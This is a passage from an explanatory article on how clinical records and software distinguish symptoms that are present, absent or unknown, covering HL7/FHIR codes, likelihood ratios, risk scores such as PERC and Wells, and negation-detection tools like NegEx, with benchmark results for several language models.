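The effect does not appear in every study. Thomas and Klein found higher rates with yes/no grids in five web experiments, regardless of topic or country. But MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* describes two smaller surveys with no significant difference. In the first, 72.1% of participants preferred the tick list and 13.4% the yes/no grid. Even when both formats produce the same number of yes answers, only the yes/no format separates a "no" from a skipped question.

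Yes/no questions still leave some blanks. In *A randomized trial of mailed questionnaires versus telephone interviews*, people filling in a postal form skipped about 1% of stand-alone questions and 3% to 6% of those further down a block. On the telephone, hardly anyone missed a question. Postal respondents also chose "don't know" more often, at 10.2% against 3.3% for one question about their health. An interviewer may have helped people work out an answer or made them reluctant to admit they had none. A form could combine the two methods by offering "not sure" on paper and having a clinician ask the patient about any gaps.

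### How record standards store the reason

When one computer system sends a patient's record to another, the reason a field is empty can be lost, even if the sender knew it. HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes codes to prevent this. Its *NullFlavor* (2019) lists these codes, called "null flavours", which include "not asked", "asked but unknown" (for example, the patient did not know) and "temporarily unavailable". Another, "masked", means the sender is withholding information for privacy or other reasons. HL7 warns that this code can breach confidentiality, because it reveals that there is something to hide.

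HL7 does not class "not applicable" as an unknown and gives the example of the last menstrual period for a male. But a transgender man whose record gives his sex as male may still have periods, and software that fills in "not applicable" from that field would stop anyone from asking him about them.

HL7's newer standard, FHIR, has a similar list of "data absent reasons" that, unlike the null flavours, includes a code for patients who declined to answer. Neither list has a specific code for conflicting answers or for a reply the microphone missed. These omissions are natural in a standard for fields that people fill in, but a scribe that works from a conversation will need to store such cases some other way.

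FHIR records diagnoses separately, in a type of record called Condition. A condition that a doctor only suspects can have the status "unconfirmed", "provisional" or "differential". HL7's *R6 Ballot (1st Full Ballot)*, a draft of the next version of FHIR, reserves the status "refuted" for conditions that someone considered present until later evidence ruled them out. A patient who has never had high blood pressure and says so on a pre-operative checklist should therefore not get a "refuted" entry. The question and answer go into a different type of record, a questionnaire response or an observation.

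In 2018 Mark Kramer sent HL7 a request titled *Condition needs an "absent" status distinct from "refuted."* The working group rejected it by ten votes to none, arguing that a question and its answer already convey absence and that absent conditions rarely matter enough to track on a patient's problem list. A participant in a FHIR Chat (2018) discussion among software developers made a point much like Reiter's, writing that nobody would list the 90,000 conditions that a patient does not have, "Just the 10 important ones."

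HL7's choice keeps problem lists short, but a program that reads only Condition records finds nothing about high blood pressure whether the patient denied having it or nobody asked. To tell the two apart, it must also search the questionnaire answers. During the pandemic, developers who needed to record COVID-19 symptoms as absent worked around this limitation. SNOMED International's *COVID-19 Symptoms Absent* describes a field added to the Condition record to show how certain the absence is.

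Other standards record absence more directly. SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of coded clinical terms, has the values "known present", "known absent" and "unknown", which a record can attach to any finding. The openEHR specification for health records has separate templates for excluding a condition and for stating that information is missing, so a system that uses it stores "no history of asthma" and "no information about asthma" as different kinds of entry.

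### Three records about allergies

These codes matter for allergies, for example, because a prescriber often has to act on the record at once. HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, the draft FHIR specification for allergy records, distinguishes three situations that can all look like "no allergies" on a screen.

| What the record contains | What it means | What a prescriber should do |
|---|---|---|
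| An entry coded "no known allergy" | Somebody reviewed the patient's allergies and identified none | Check the date and source, then prescribe |
| An empty list marked "not asked" | Nobody has asked the patient | Ask before prescribing |
| An empty list without a reason, or no list at all | The writer may have left allergies out as irrelevant, or may not have asked | Check other records and ask |

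A program that warns prescribers only when it finds an entry matching the drug will give no warning in any of these cases. To be safe, it would also have to check for a "no known allergy" entry and, if there is none, prompt the prescriber to ask. Medplum's developer documentation, *Representing Allergies*, similarly recommends that the record flag an unknown allergy status so that staff know to collect it.

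Even "no known allergy" is weaker than "no allergy". A person who has never taken penicillin can truthfully report no known allergy to it and still react to it later.

FHIR also allows a system to mark an empty list "nil known", which HL7 defines as a clinical judgement that there is nothing to list "after reasonable investigation". A copy of the definition in icanbwell's software documentation adds that a computer should not assert this by default just because it has no other information. HL7 prefers the coded entry for allergies, because a program searching for allergy entries would otherwise find none. A list can also carry only one reason for being empty, so, as a participant in FHIR Chat's *no known allergies/medications/problems* pointed out, it cannot record both "no known drug allergies" and "no known food allergies".

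Coded negatives can go out of date. If a record contains "no known food allergies" and a clinician adds an intolerance to grape flavouring, HL7 tells systems to take the old negative off the list and requires them to change its status to "refuted". A refuted "penicillin allergy" entry means that the patient is not allergic to penicillin, but a refuted "no known allergy" entry means that an allergy has been found. Software that treats every refuted entry as an absent allergy would get the second one backwards.

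Names can cause the same confusion. A draft specification for patient summaries in Sri Lanka, *LK NEHR Sri Lanka Patient Summary (IPS based) Implementation Guide* (2025), includes a record type called "NoAllergies", described as meaning that no information about allergies is available. A programmer who relied on the name alone would use it for patients who have no allergies.

### How many reasons clinicians will record

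There are 16 null flavour codes and 15 codes in the FHIR data-absent-reason list. A doctor with ten minutes per patient will not choose among 15 reasons for every gap, and some will not record even a plain "no". *Early detection of oral cancer* describes a screening study in which dentists filled in more than 4,000 assessment sheets. On the yes/no question about referral and further treatment, they ticked "yes" for 99 patients and rarely ticked "no", so most sheets had no answer. Checks during data entry then filled the gaps automatically. That may have been reasonable for referrals, because a dentist who made one was unlikely to forget to tick "yes", but it would have produced thousands of unsupported negatives for a symptom that the dentist might not have asked about.

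Many of the codes have nothing to do with taking a history, so their number is less of a problem than it looks. The null flavours "negative infinity" and "trace", for example, describe quantities. An older HL7 table, the expanded yes/no indicator, combines "yes" and "no" with a few reasons such as "not asked", "asked but unknown" and "not applicable". For a clinical history, three reasons would cover most gaps: "not asked", "no clear answer" and "patient does not know". "No clear answer" can include evasive, inaudible and contradictory replies, since the usual remedy for all of them is to ask the patient again. Merging them loses some detail, such as whether a recording is worth replaying, but software can store that without displaying it.

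Software can also fill in most of the reasons. A program that questions patients has a log of what it asked. An automated scribe can suggest "not asked" when a symptom does not appear in the transcript and "no clear answer" when the audio is poor, and the clinician can correct mistakes. They need to do this only for symptoms that bear on the patient's complaint or treatment. If the clinician does nothing, the item should stay unknown, because a form or program that defaults to "no" records every skipped question as a negative, even if it offers codes for the different kinds of unknown.

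## What a wrong status does to diagnosis and treatment

A doctor who reads a form that defaults to "no" will count every negative as evidence, including those nobody established. How much this distorts a diagnosis depends on how strongly each finding counts for or against that diagnosis, and whether the doctor weighs the findings informally or enters them into a scoring rule.

### Likelihood ratios

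A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding counts for or against a disease. Each symptom has one ratio for when it is present (LR+) and another for when it is absent (LR−):

LR+ = P(symptom | disease) / P(symptom | no disease)

LR− = P(no symptom | disease) / P(no symptom | no disease)

The bar means "given", so P(symptom | disease) is the share of people with the disease who have the symptom. If 60% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it have a symptom, LR+ is 60/20, or 3, and LR− is 40/80, or 0.5.

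Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a disease after a finding, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not. A probability of 15% therefore corresponds to odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

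For a patient whose probability starts at 15%, the symptom above raises it to 34.6% if present and lowers it to 8.1% if absent.

If nobody established whether the patient has the symptom, the probability should stay at 15%, which amounts to multiplying the odds by 1. The reason is that the probability of a disease *D* is always an average over the two possibilities for a finding *f*:

P(*D*) = P(*D* | *f*) × P(*f*) + P(*D* | not *f*) × P(not *f*)

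Among 1,000 patients who each have a 15% chance of the disease, about 150 would have it. Of those, 90 would have the symptom, as would 170 of the 850 without the disease. The disease would then be present in 34.6% of the 260 patients with the symptom and 8.1% of the 740 without the symptom. A patient nobody asked could belong to either group, so their chance of having the disease is still 15%, the weighted average of the two figures.

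Recording the symptom as absent puts all 1,000 patients in the lower-risk group. If the record lists two symptoms as absent, each with an LR− of 0.5, the odds fall to 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.044, and the probability to about 4.2%. A reader of these notes would expect 42 cases among the 1,000 patients, when there are 150. A doctor who tests only patients with a probability above 5% would test none of them.

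Recording the opposite of a patient's answer does more damage than inventing an answer. If the patient has the symptom but the record lists it as absent, the estimated odds of disease are too low by a factor of LR+/LR−, which is 6 in this example.

Published LR− values usually come from patients' own answers, so they already account for a normal number of mistaken denials but not for questions that nobody asked.

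### An example with published figures

In an aortic dissection, the inner wall of the body's main artery tears and blood forces the artery's layers apart. Dissection and two related conditions are together called acute aortic syndrome. *Evaluation of the Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Risk Prediction Tool*, a study of a scoring tool for the syndrome, reports that the risk of death rises by 2% per hour and that clinicians miss one case in four at the first visit.

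*Does This Patient Have an Acute Thoracic Aortic Dissection?* (Klompas, 2002) pooled the published evidence on the symptoms of dissection. Sudden onset of pain has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 when present and 0.3 when absent, and a history of high blood pressure has ratios of 1.6 and 0.5. Suppose that other features have raised a patient's probability of dissection to 15%, and that nobody asks how the pain began or whether the patient has high blood pressure. If the note records a gradual onset and no high blood pressure, these two findings multiply the odds by 0.15 and lower the probability to 2.6%. If the patient in fact had a sudden onset and has high blood pressure, the probability should be 31%.

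Few patients with chest pain start near 15%. *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome* estimates one case in every 980 emergency visits for chest pain without an injury. From there, the same two negatives reduce the chance to about 1 in 6,500. This probably changes nothing for most patients, because a doctor would not scan someone at 1 in 980 without another reason. Wrong negatives matter most for patients close to the point at which a doctor would order a scan.

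The ratios are uncertain because they come from patients whom doctors already suspected of having a dissection and had sent for imaging. About half of these patients had one. Klompas warns that this selection probably makes the absence of sudden pain look more reassuring than it is.

Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes that the findings are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it, which is often false. West, Goodacre and Sampson (2007), in *The value of clinical features in the diagnosis of acute pulmonary embolism*, pooled 18 studies of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The LR− was 0.43 for sudden breathlessness and 0.52 for breathlessness of any kind. A patient who is not breathless cannot be suddenly breathless, so recording "no sudden breathlessness" as well adds no information. Multiplying the two ratios lowers the patient's probability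 of embolism from 15% to 3.8%, whereas "no breathlessness" alone lowers it only to 8.4%. Splitting one answer into several negatives in a note makes this mistake more likely, even when each negative is true.

### Evidence from missed dissections

Two studies of patients with confirmed dissections suggest that doctors miss the diagnosis more often when they leave questions unasked. *Quality of History Taking in Patients with Aortic Dissection* (Rosman, 1998) reviewed 83 charts. Doctors suspected dissection in 30 of the 33 patients they had asked about the quality, location and onset of the pain, but in only 22 of the 45 for whom they had skipped at least one of these questions.

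Ohle, Mc Isaac and Perry (2019), in *A simple intervention to reduce your chance of missing an acute aortic dissection*, checked the charts of 194 cases for five questions about pain. Doctors missed about 20% of cases when the chart showed two questions or fewer, and 6% when it showed more. Of the 34 patients they missed, doctors diagnosed 16 with acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one) and five with pulmonary embolism. Doctors treat both conditions with drugs that prevent or dissolve clots, and Klompas notes that these drugs can be disastrous in a dissection.

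Neither study proves that asking more questions would have led to the correct diagnosis. A doctor who already suspects dissection asks about its typical symptoms, so the suspicion may have come before the questions. Ohle and colleagues also could not tell whether a doctor had failed to ask a question or had asked it and not written down the answer. They argue that a missing entry still suggests that the doctor was not thinking of dissection.

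The same ambiguity can distort the likelihood ratios that doctors rely on. Klompas compares two studies of pain described as tearing or ripping. In one, doctors asked every patient about a fixed list of symptoms, and 62% of those with a dissection reported such pain. The other relied on existing charts and found it in 7%. The LR+ was 10.8 in the first study and 1.2 in the second. Klompas considers the higher figure more accurate. The most likely explanation for the gap is that many charts did not mention the type of pain and the researchers had to count those patients as not having it.

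Doctors leave out negative findings more often than positive ones. *What is important to the GP in recognizing acute appendicitis in children* reports this pattern among GPs and concludes that researchers cannot treat missing findings as random, which makes the gaps hard to correct for. For research databases, *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* proposes the terms "strong no" for a disease that someone looked for and did not find, and "weak no" for a disease that only lacks a code in the record.

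### When silence is evidence

Multiplying by 1 is correct only if the answer is missing for a reason unrelated to the patient's condition, such as a trolley drowning it out. It is less clearly correct when a doctor asks, "What's bothering you today?" and the patient describes only a rash. A patient with crushing chest pain would probably have mentioned it, so not mentioning it is some evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

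Peot and Shachter (1998), in *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, built this reasoning into diagnostic software. They pointed out that patients tend to volunteer the symptoms they have, and that clinicians ask first about the symptoms they expect to find. But programs of the time treated every unmentioned symptom as uninformative.

Their model describes each symptom with two numbers. The reportability, *R*, is the probability that a patient who has the symptom will mention it in answer to an open question. The reporting bias, *B*, is how many times likelier a patient is to mention having the symptom than to mention not having it. A patient without the symptom therefore brings it up with probability *R*/*B*. The likelihood ratio for silence compares the chances of not mentioning it:

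LR(silence) = (1 − *R*) / (1 − *R*/*B*) = *B*(1 − *R*) / (*B* − *R*)

In their example, a skin clinic sets *R* at 0.95 for a rash and *B* at 5. The ratio for silence is then 0.05/0.81, or 0.06, so a patient who does not mention a rash almost certainly has none. For a symptom that only one patient in five would volunteer, the same formula gives 0.83, so silence is very weak evidence that the symptom is absent.

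Most symptoms lie between these. In the Tanzanian drug trial described by Allen and colleagues, the general question brought out 285 of 530 items of medical history, so average reportability was about 54%. If people hardly ever volunteer that they do not have something, the ratio for silence is about 0.46. Silence is then evidence that a symptom is absent, but much weaker evidence than a "no". The 54% is also an average over everything on the checklist, and people in a drug trial may answer differently from people who are ill.

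Peot and Shachter also let the program learn how talkative a patient is. In an artificial example, a heart attack and a skin condition each start at a probability of 1%. The heart attack always causes chest pain, and the skin condition always causes a rash. If the patient reports only the rash, the probability of a heart attack falls to 0.18%, because someone who mentions a minor complaint would very likely have mentioned a major one. If the patient reports only chest pain, the probability of the skin condition falls less, to 0.4%.

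One test of the model used a program that diagnoses trapped nerves in the arm and hand. The program was given three symptoms of a nerve trapped at the elbow. Without the model, it rated carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve trapped at the wrist, nearly as likely as the elbow problem, only because carpal tunnel syndrome was so common at the clinic. With the model set to a strong reporting bias, the probabilities of the competing diagnoses fell by more than a factor of ten.

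The model assumes that patients tell the truth, and its simple version also assumes that leaving out one symptom has no bearing on leaving out another. The values of *R* and *B* in the examples are the judgement of whoever built the program, not measurements. Peot and Shachter doubted that a more refined model would be worth the effort, because it would mainly change the order of the follow-up questions, and the answer to a direct question about a symptom overrides whatever the program inferred from silence.

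*Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* objects more broadly that modelling why information is missing can be as hard as modelling the disease. It proposes a cautious rule that considers every value the missing item could have and reports the resulting range of probabilities. For the symptom with ratios of 3 and 0.5, the range would be 8.1% to 34.6%. The rule avoids guessing, but the range may be too wide to help with a decision.

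Whichever method a program uses, the record should list an unmentioned symptom as unknown and show whether the doctor asked an open question. A later reader can then assign the omission a likelihood ratio of 0.46, 0.83 or 1. If the record lists the symptom as absent, the reader will apply the full LR− and cannot tell that the patient never denied having it.

### Scoring rules

Emergency doctors often use short scoring rules instead of estimating probabilities. The PERC rule lets a doctor dismiss pulmonary embolism without any test, provided the doctor already puts its probability below 15%. The patient must meet all eight criteria:

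- age under 50
- pulse under 100
- blood oxygen saturation above 94%
- no swelling of one leg
- no coughing of blood
- no recent injury or surgery
- no earlier clot
- no use of oestrogen

Among the low-risk patients who met all eight criteria in the original study, 1.4% had an embolism, according to *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism in emergency low-risk patients*. At least four of the criteria depend mainly on what the patient says. Software that adds a point for each failed criterion and rules out embolism at zero will treat a blank as a criterion met. In the chest-pain consultation, the careless note's "no leg swelling" would count towards ruling out an embolism, although nobody had established it.

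Some of these errors would barely change a likelihood calculation. The blog post *What are the clinical predictors of PE?* reproduces likelihood ratios from West and colleagues for the absence of recent surgery (0.90), an earlier clot (0.94) and coughing blood (0.98). Inventing all three negatives lowers a patient's estimated probability of PE from 15% to only 12.8%. In the PERC rule, the same three entries can decide whether the patient gets a test at all. The 1.4% figure then no longer applies, because it describes patients who really met every criterion.

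The Wells score is another points-based rule for pulmonary embolism. A total above 4 means an embolism is likely and the patient should have a CT scan. A patient who scores 4 or less first has a D-dimer test, a blood test for signs of clotting, and needs no scan if the result is normal. A missing item is less dangerous here than in the PERC rule because a patient who wrongly scores low should still get the blood test.

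In *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria*, Zhang, Rameau and colleagues (2022) describe software they wrote to calculate the Wells score from a patient's record. It gives no points for anything it cannot find. They compared it with two clinicians' reading of the full charts for 202 emergency visits in New York.

| Wells item | Points | Patients with the item, according to the clinicians | Of these, patients the software caught |
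|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in the leg | 3 | 28 | 15 |
| Recent immobility or surgery | 1.5 | 22 | 15 |
| Earlier clot | 1.5 | 32 | 29 |
| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 | 87 | 87 |
| Coughing blood | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Active cancer | 1 | 47 | 41 |

The score also gives 3 points if the doctor thinks an embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. The software gave everyone these points because every patient had gone on to have a scan.

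The software found every fast pulse, which is a measurement, but missed nearly half of the leg signs. In 12 of the 13 missed cases, the sign was in the doctor's notes, but the software searched only the triage nurse's. It wrongly placed nine patients in the "unlikely" group, five because of missed leg signs, two because the coded list of diagnoses did not show an earlier embolism, and two because it missed recent surgery. It also wrongly placed seven in the "likely" group, three because it found a phrase such as "leg swelling" and overlooked the negation in front of it. The errors harmed nobody, because the study was retrospective, but they show that "not found" can mean the software looked in the wrong place.

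Joyce, McMullen and colleagues (2025) tested software that helps decide which patients with a pulmonary embolism can go home (*Performance of an Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index Score Calculator*). The software placed 477 of 500 patients in the correct risk group. Of the 23 errors, 15 put a high-risk patient in the low-risk group. Most errors in individual items of the score concerned past illnesses, particularly cancer. The software was also less accurate for patients who were new to the hospital system (the odds of a correct score were 0.42 times those of other patients). New patients had no earlier record that could have listed a cancer, and the software scored the missing history as no cancer.

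Coded fields often lack the items that a risk score needs. Perry, Hossain and Taylor (2018), in *Assessment of the Feasibility of automated, real-time clinical decision support*, checked emergency records for the items in two popular scores, CURB-65 for pneumonia and HEART for chest pain. Coded fields contained all the items for 26.8% of the CURB-65 patients and 67.8% of the HEART patients, but for only 21% and 11% before the patient left the department. Half of the chest-pain patients had left within 248 minutes, while staff typically entered their risk factors, which are part of the HEART score, after 342 minutes.

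### What a score can do about a missing item

Some tools give no result when data are missing. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a hospital system that displays "Missing Data" in place of a score. This is safe, but a HEART calculator that did the same and read only coded fields would have shown no score for 89% of the patients in Perry and colleagues' study before they left.

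Others fill the gap with the most common value. *A clinical score for identifying active tuberculosis while awaiting microbiological results* tested this approach because clinicians in the field would need a quick method. The most common value was not always "absent", so a missing answer about how long symptoms had lasted added a point, while a missing answer about diabetes did not. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* recommends estimating the missing value from what is known about the individual patient. This is close to the averaging formula above, with P(*f*) adjusted to the patient, but it needs a suitable set of past records.

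An additive score can also be checked more simply by calculating the total twice, once with the unknown items counted as absent and once as present. Suppose a patient has 3 Wells points and nobody knows whether they have had a clot before. The total is either 3 or 4.5, which fall on different sides of the cut-off, so someone should ask. If the patient also has a fast pulse, the total is 4.5 or 6, and both lead to a scan. The same check works for the PERC rule. A 62-year-old fails it on age, so it does not matter for this rule that nobody asked about oestrogen.

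### Six ways to confuse the three statuses

A record can replace each of the three statuses with either of the other two.

| What the consultation established | What the record contains | Possible harm | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Missed diagnosis; unsafe drug, such as penicillin for an allergic patient | The patient, on reading the note; the clinician who heard the answer |
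| Present | Unknown | Delay; missed diagnosis or unsafe drug if nobody asks again | The next clinician who sees the gap |
| Absent | Present | Needless test; withheld drug | The patient, when a clinician mentions the condition |
| Absent | Unknown | Repeated question; needless test | The patient, who has already answered |
| Unknown | Present | Needless test; withheld drug, such as aspirin during a heart attack because of an invented allergy | A clinician who asks for details, such as what reaction the patient had |
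| Unknown | Absent | Missed diagnosis; unsafe drug | Someone who checks the recording, or remembers that the question never came up |

A false "present" usually leads somebody to order a test or choose another drug, which gives the patient a chance to object, but a false "absent" gives nobody a reason to act. The patient may go home unaware of the mistake, and if the dissection or allergy comes to light later, staff may assume the patient gave a wrong answer. The error in the last row is the hardest to catch, because even the clinician who signs the note may not remember which of thirty routine questions they skipped.

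### The cost of too many unknowns

Software could avoid false negatives by recording an item as unknown whenever its status was at all uncertain, but this would discard information. If a patient clearly denied both symptoms in the 15% example, the right figure is 4.2%, but recording them as unknown leaves it at 15%. The patient may then have a scan they do not need.

Scans can do harm. Zhang and colleagues cite a 14% risk of kidney injury from the contrast dye used in CT scans for pulmonary embolism, and a lifetime cancer risk of up to 2.76% from the radiation. According to Ohle and colleagues, 98% of CT scans for aortic dissection are negative. The PERC rule exists because testing can do harm. By the calculation behind it, even a D-dimer test does more harm than good when the probability of pulmonary embolism is below 1.8%, because a positive result leads to a scan.

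Unknown items also take up clinicians' time. Somebody has to ask the patient about each one, though the patient may have answered already, and a clinician who sees forty such flags in every note will stop reading them. At Zhang and colleagues' hospitals, an earlier version of the Wells tool required doctors to enter the items by hand. Scans ordered by doctors who used it found an embolism 38% more often than other doctors' scans, but doctors dismissed the tool in 65% of cases.

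A record can keep every unknown but should flag only the few for which "present" and "absent" would lead to different treatment. If a patient with chest pain is about to receive a clot-dissolving drug, software should flag that nobody asked how suddenly the pain began, because sudden onset can suggest an aortic dissection, which would make the drug dangerous. If nobody asked about itchy skin, the software can record it as unknown without flagging it.

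## How software decides whether a condition is present, absent or unknown

Before software can flag a question that nobody asked, it must work out which questions the consultation answered. Most methods for this come from research on written notes, in which a doctor has already turned the patient's answers into statements. The software finds each condition in the note and gives it an assertion status, a label such as "present" or "absent". Conversations are harder because the doctor often names the symptom in a question and the patient answers in a separate reply.

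### Rules for finding negations

In 2001 Wendy Chapman and colleagues published NegEx, a set of rules for finding negated conditions in hospital notes, and researchers still compare new systems with it. On the sentence "Denies fever, cough or leg swelling but reports sweating", the rules work as follows:

1. Find the conditions. A medical word list picks out fever, cough, leg swelling and sweating.
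2. Find a trigger phrase. NegEx has a list of phrases that signal negation, such as "no" and "denies". Here it finds "denies".
3. Set the scope, which is the stretch of text the trigger applies to. It begins with the word after "denies".
4. Stop at a terminating word. "But" marks a change of direction, so the scope ends there.
5. Label the conditions. Fever, cough and leg swelling are inside the scope, so they count as negated. Sweating is outside it and gets no mark, which most programs then read as "present".

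Implementations end the scope of a negation in different ways, each with its own errors. Some use a fixed window of about five words. In "Denies fever but reports sweating", the window includes sweating, so the software wrongly marks it absent. In "Denies fever, cough, nausea, vomiting, dizziness or leg swelling", the window ends before "leg swelling", so the software marks it present although the patient denied it. Other implementations continue the scope until a terminating word, such as "but", or the end of the sentence. They handle both of those sentences correctly, but may fail on "Denies fever, has had a cough for two weeks", where no terminating word separates the two halves and the software marks the cough absent.

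Some phrases only look like negations. "No increase in leg swelling" suggests that the leg is swollen, so NegEx also has a list of phrases to ignore.

ConText, a later extension, also uses this method to decide whether the condition belongs to the patient or someone else, and whether it is current. In "Mother had a heart attack at 59", the trigger "mother" assigns the heart attack to a relative. In "history of pneumonia", the trigger "history of" places the pneumonia in the past.

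Triggers of this second kind can mislead. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tested a system that answers questions from hospital records and found that the system's rules classified "history of heart failure" as resolved heart failure. Doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition the patient still has.

### Six labels for a mentioned condition

The 2010 i2b2 challenge, a competition for software that reads hospital notes, used six labels. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each label and counts how often it occurs in the challenge's test notes. The last column of the table below matches each label to the statuses a clinical history needs.

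| Label | Example | Mentions | Status for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient's blood oxygen fell overnight | 8,622 | Present |
| Absent | No evidence of diarrhoea during the stay | 2,594 | Absent |
| Possible | A small stroke, "likely embolic" | 652 | Possible |
| Hypothetical | A painkiller to take if pain occurs | 445 | Unknown, from this mention alone |
| Conditional | Short of breath after one flight of stairs | 148 | Present, on exertion |
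| Someone else's | The patient's mother had a heart attack | 131 | Unknown for the patient, present in the family history |

"Conditional" is the easiest label to mistranslate. Breathlessness on the stairs gets this label, but it is a symptom the patient has, and an important one in someone with chest pain. A program that copies only the "present" mentions into a problem list would drop it.

The "possible" example shows a different difficulty. The patient certainly had a stroke, and the doctor was unsure only whether a clot had travelled from elsewhere to cause it. Software has to attach the doubt to the cause and record the stroke as present. The rules in Stinard's system misread a similar sentence, "edema, likely due to noncompliance", as meaning that the patient might have swelling, when the doctor doubted only the reason for it.

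"Absent" covers both a patient's denial and a finding by a clinician. Kocaman and colleagues give "patient denies nausea" as an example, and Stinard's rules use "denies" and "ruled out" as triggers for the same label. The label therefore does not record the source of the finding, but software can keep that information by also saving the trigger phrase.

### Conditions that the note never mentions

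NegEx, ConText and the i2b2 labels apply only to conditions mentioned in the text. The example sentence above mentions four symptoms, so NegEx returns four results. It returns nothing for nausea, which the sentence does not mention, and cannot flag the omission. A later program that needs a status for nausea has to decide how to treat the lack of a result.

The decision is easy to overlook because the usual tests never involve it. Every item in the i2b2 test is a condition that appears in a note, so a system could label them all correctly and still pass its output to a program that records every other symptom as absent. High scores for "absent" therefore show that software can recognize a written negative, but not whether it will record conditions as absent when the notes don't mention them.

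For questions about a patient's past, Stinard's system labels a condition "resolved" if the notes from an earlier hospital stay mention it and the notes from the latest stay do not. That is reasonable for pneumonia. But if a patient with asthma comes back with a broken wrist and nobody mentions the asthma, the rule would record the asthma as resolved.

The program that scored the answers in Stinard's test also counted unknown findings as absent. It marked answers to negation questions by looking for words such as "no" and "denies". One version of the system, which used no language model, replied to nearly every question that it had found "no" relevant information. The scoring program counted that "no" as a negative finding, so this version scored 99.1% on the negation questions without answering them. Stinard noticed the error and treats the true score as zero.

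A correct label can also be lost in storage. Stinard points out that OMOP, a common format for research databases, leaves negated conditions out of its main table of conditions. A program that reads only that table cannot tell a recorded "no asthma" from no mention of asthma. FHIR's Condition records have the same problem.

The remedy is for the software to work from a list of items that matter for the patient's complaint, as well as from the mentions in the note. For chest pain, the list would include sudden onset, leg swelling and sweating. The software looks for mentions of each item and records "unknown" when it finds none. Someone has to choose the list, and the software will not record an item that is missing from both the list and the note.

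### How accurate the labels are

Researchers usually score each label separately, using two measures. Precision is the share of the mentions given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the mentions deserving a label that get it. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Kocaman and colleagues compared several systems on the i2b2 test notes. The F1 scores for three of the labels were:

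| System | Present | Absent | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), trained on i2b2 notes | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.759 |
| BioBERT, a smaller model, trained on i2b2 notes | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.692 |
| Amazon's medical text service | 0.882 | 0.788 | 0.659 |
| Microsoft's medical text service | no such label | 0.761 | 0.583 |
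| NegEx | no such label | 0.897 | no such label |

Every system that used both labels did worse on "possible" than on "absent". The trained Llama model is close to perfect on negation, but if its recall is about equal to its F1 score, it still misses about 65 of the 2,594 absent mentions.

The comparison gives the first two systems an advantage. Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells clinical language software. They trained both models on notes from the same source as the test, whereas GPT-4o had no such training. GPT-4o also received versions of the notes in which the researchers had replaced medical terms, because the challenge rules forbid sending the original notes to an outside service.

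NegEx's F1 of 0.897 on negation, which appears to match GPT-4o's, is too high. NegEx matched 1,978 of the 2,594 absent mentions. If the other 616 counted as misses, its F1 could not exceed 0.865 even with perfect precision, so the 0.897 must leave out at least some of them. Its recall in this test was about 76%, close to the 77.8% that Stinard quotes from the original evaluation. NegEx labels 100 mentions in about a second on an ordinary processor, while the trained Llama model takes nearly five minutes on a graphics processor. A programmer can also see exactly which NegEx rule caused an error.

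Stinard's system also uses rules, with 122 trigger patterns. On 189 mentions that Stinard labelled, it scored 0.970 for "absent" and 0.667 for "possible". It found every possible mention, but half of the mentions it labelled "possible" were wrong. Most of its errors came from words such as "likely" and "concerning for", which it treated as signs of doubt in sentences where Stinard judged the condition to be present. The gap between the two scores, 0.303, is wider than for any system in the i2b2 table, where the widest is 0.216. But the sample contained only 15 possible mentions, so the 0.667 is a rough estimate.

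Doctors mean different things by "likely", so some of the difficulty in identifying "possible" conditions comes from the notes rather than the software. A better model cannot tell how confident a doctor was if the doctor didn't make that clear.

Tests of newer models are less informative about individual labels. Stinard asked several models released by early 2026 questions about 43 patients. Given all of a patient's notes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.5% on questions about negation and 35.0% on questions about uncertainty. These scores used the same keyword method that gave credit for "no relevant information", and an audit found that 56% of the reference answers it checked were not fully correct. The method could also be too harsh, passing 50% of a sample of 20 uncertainty answers from the full system when Stinard, an emergency physician, judged 75% of them correct. Newer models probably do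 better, and uncertainty probably remains harder than negation, but how much harder is unclear.

The same study shows that correct labels can make answers worse if the next step uses them badly. When Stinard added assertion labels to the information the model received, its score on negation questions rose from 66.4% to 89.1%. Its score on questions about the order of events fell from 55.0% to 10.0%, because the model listed the labels instead of ordering the events. The loss disappeared once the system chose which information to supply based on the type of question.

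### Questions and answers in different turns

The rules for clinical notes assume that the negation and the condition are close together, but in a conversation the relevant words can be in another person's turn or several minutes later. Kocaman and colleagues found that 95% of the relevant words in the i2b2 notes were within nine words before the condition or 15 words after it. When they trained Llama, two sentences on either side of the condition worked better than the whole document.

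NegEx produces mostly wrong results when applied one sentence at a time to the chest-pain consultation from the first section. The table assumes that a condition without a negation trigger counts as present, as it usually does in notes.

| Topic | In the transcript | Result of the note rules | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | The doctor's question, then "no" | Present | Absent, by the patient's answer |
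| Cough | The doctor's question, then "no cough" | Both present and absent | Absent, by the patient's answer |
| Fever, leg swelling | The doctor's question, then an answer about cough | Present | Unknown |
| Sweating | Nothing | No entry | Unknown |
| Allergies | The doctor's question, with no audible reply | Present | Unknown |
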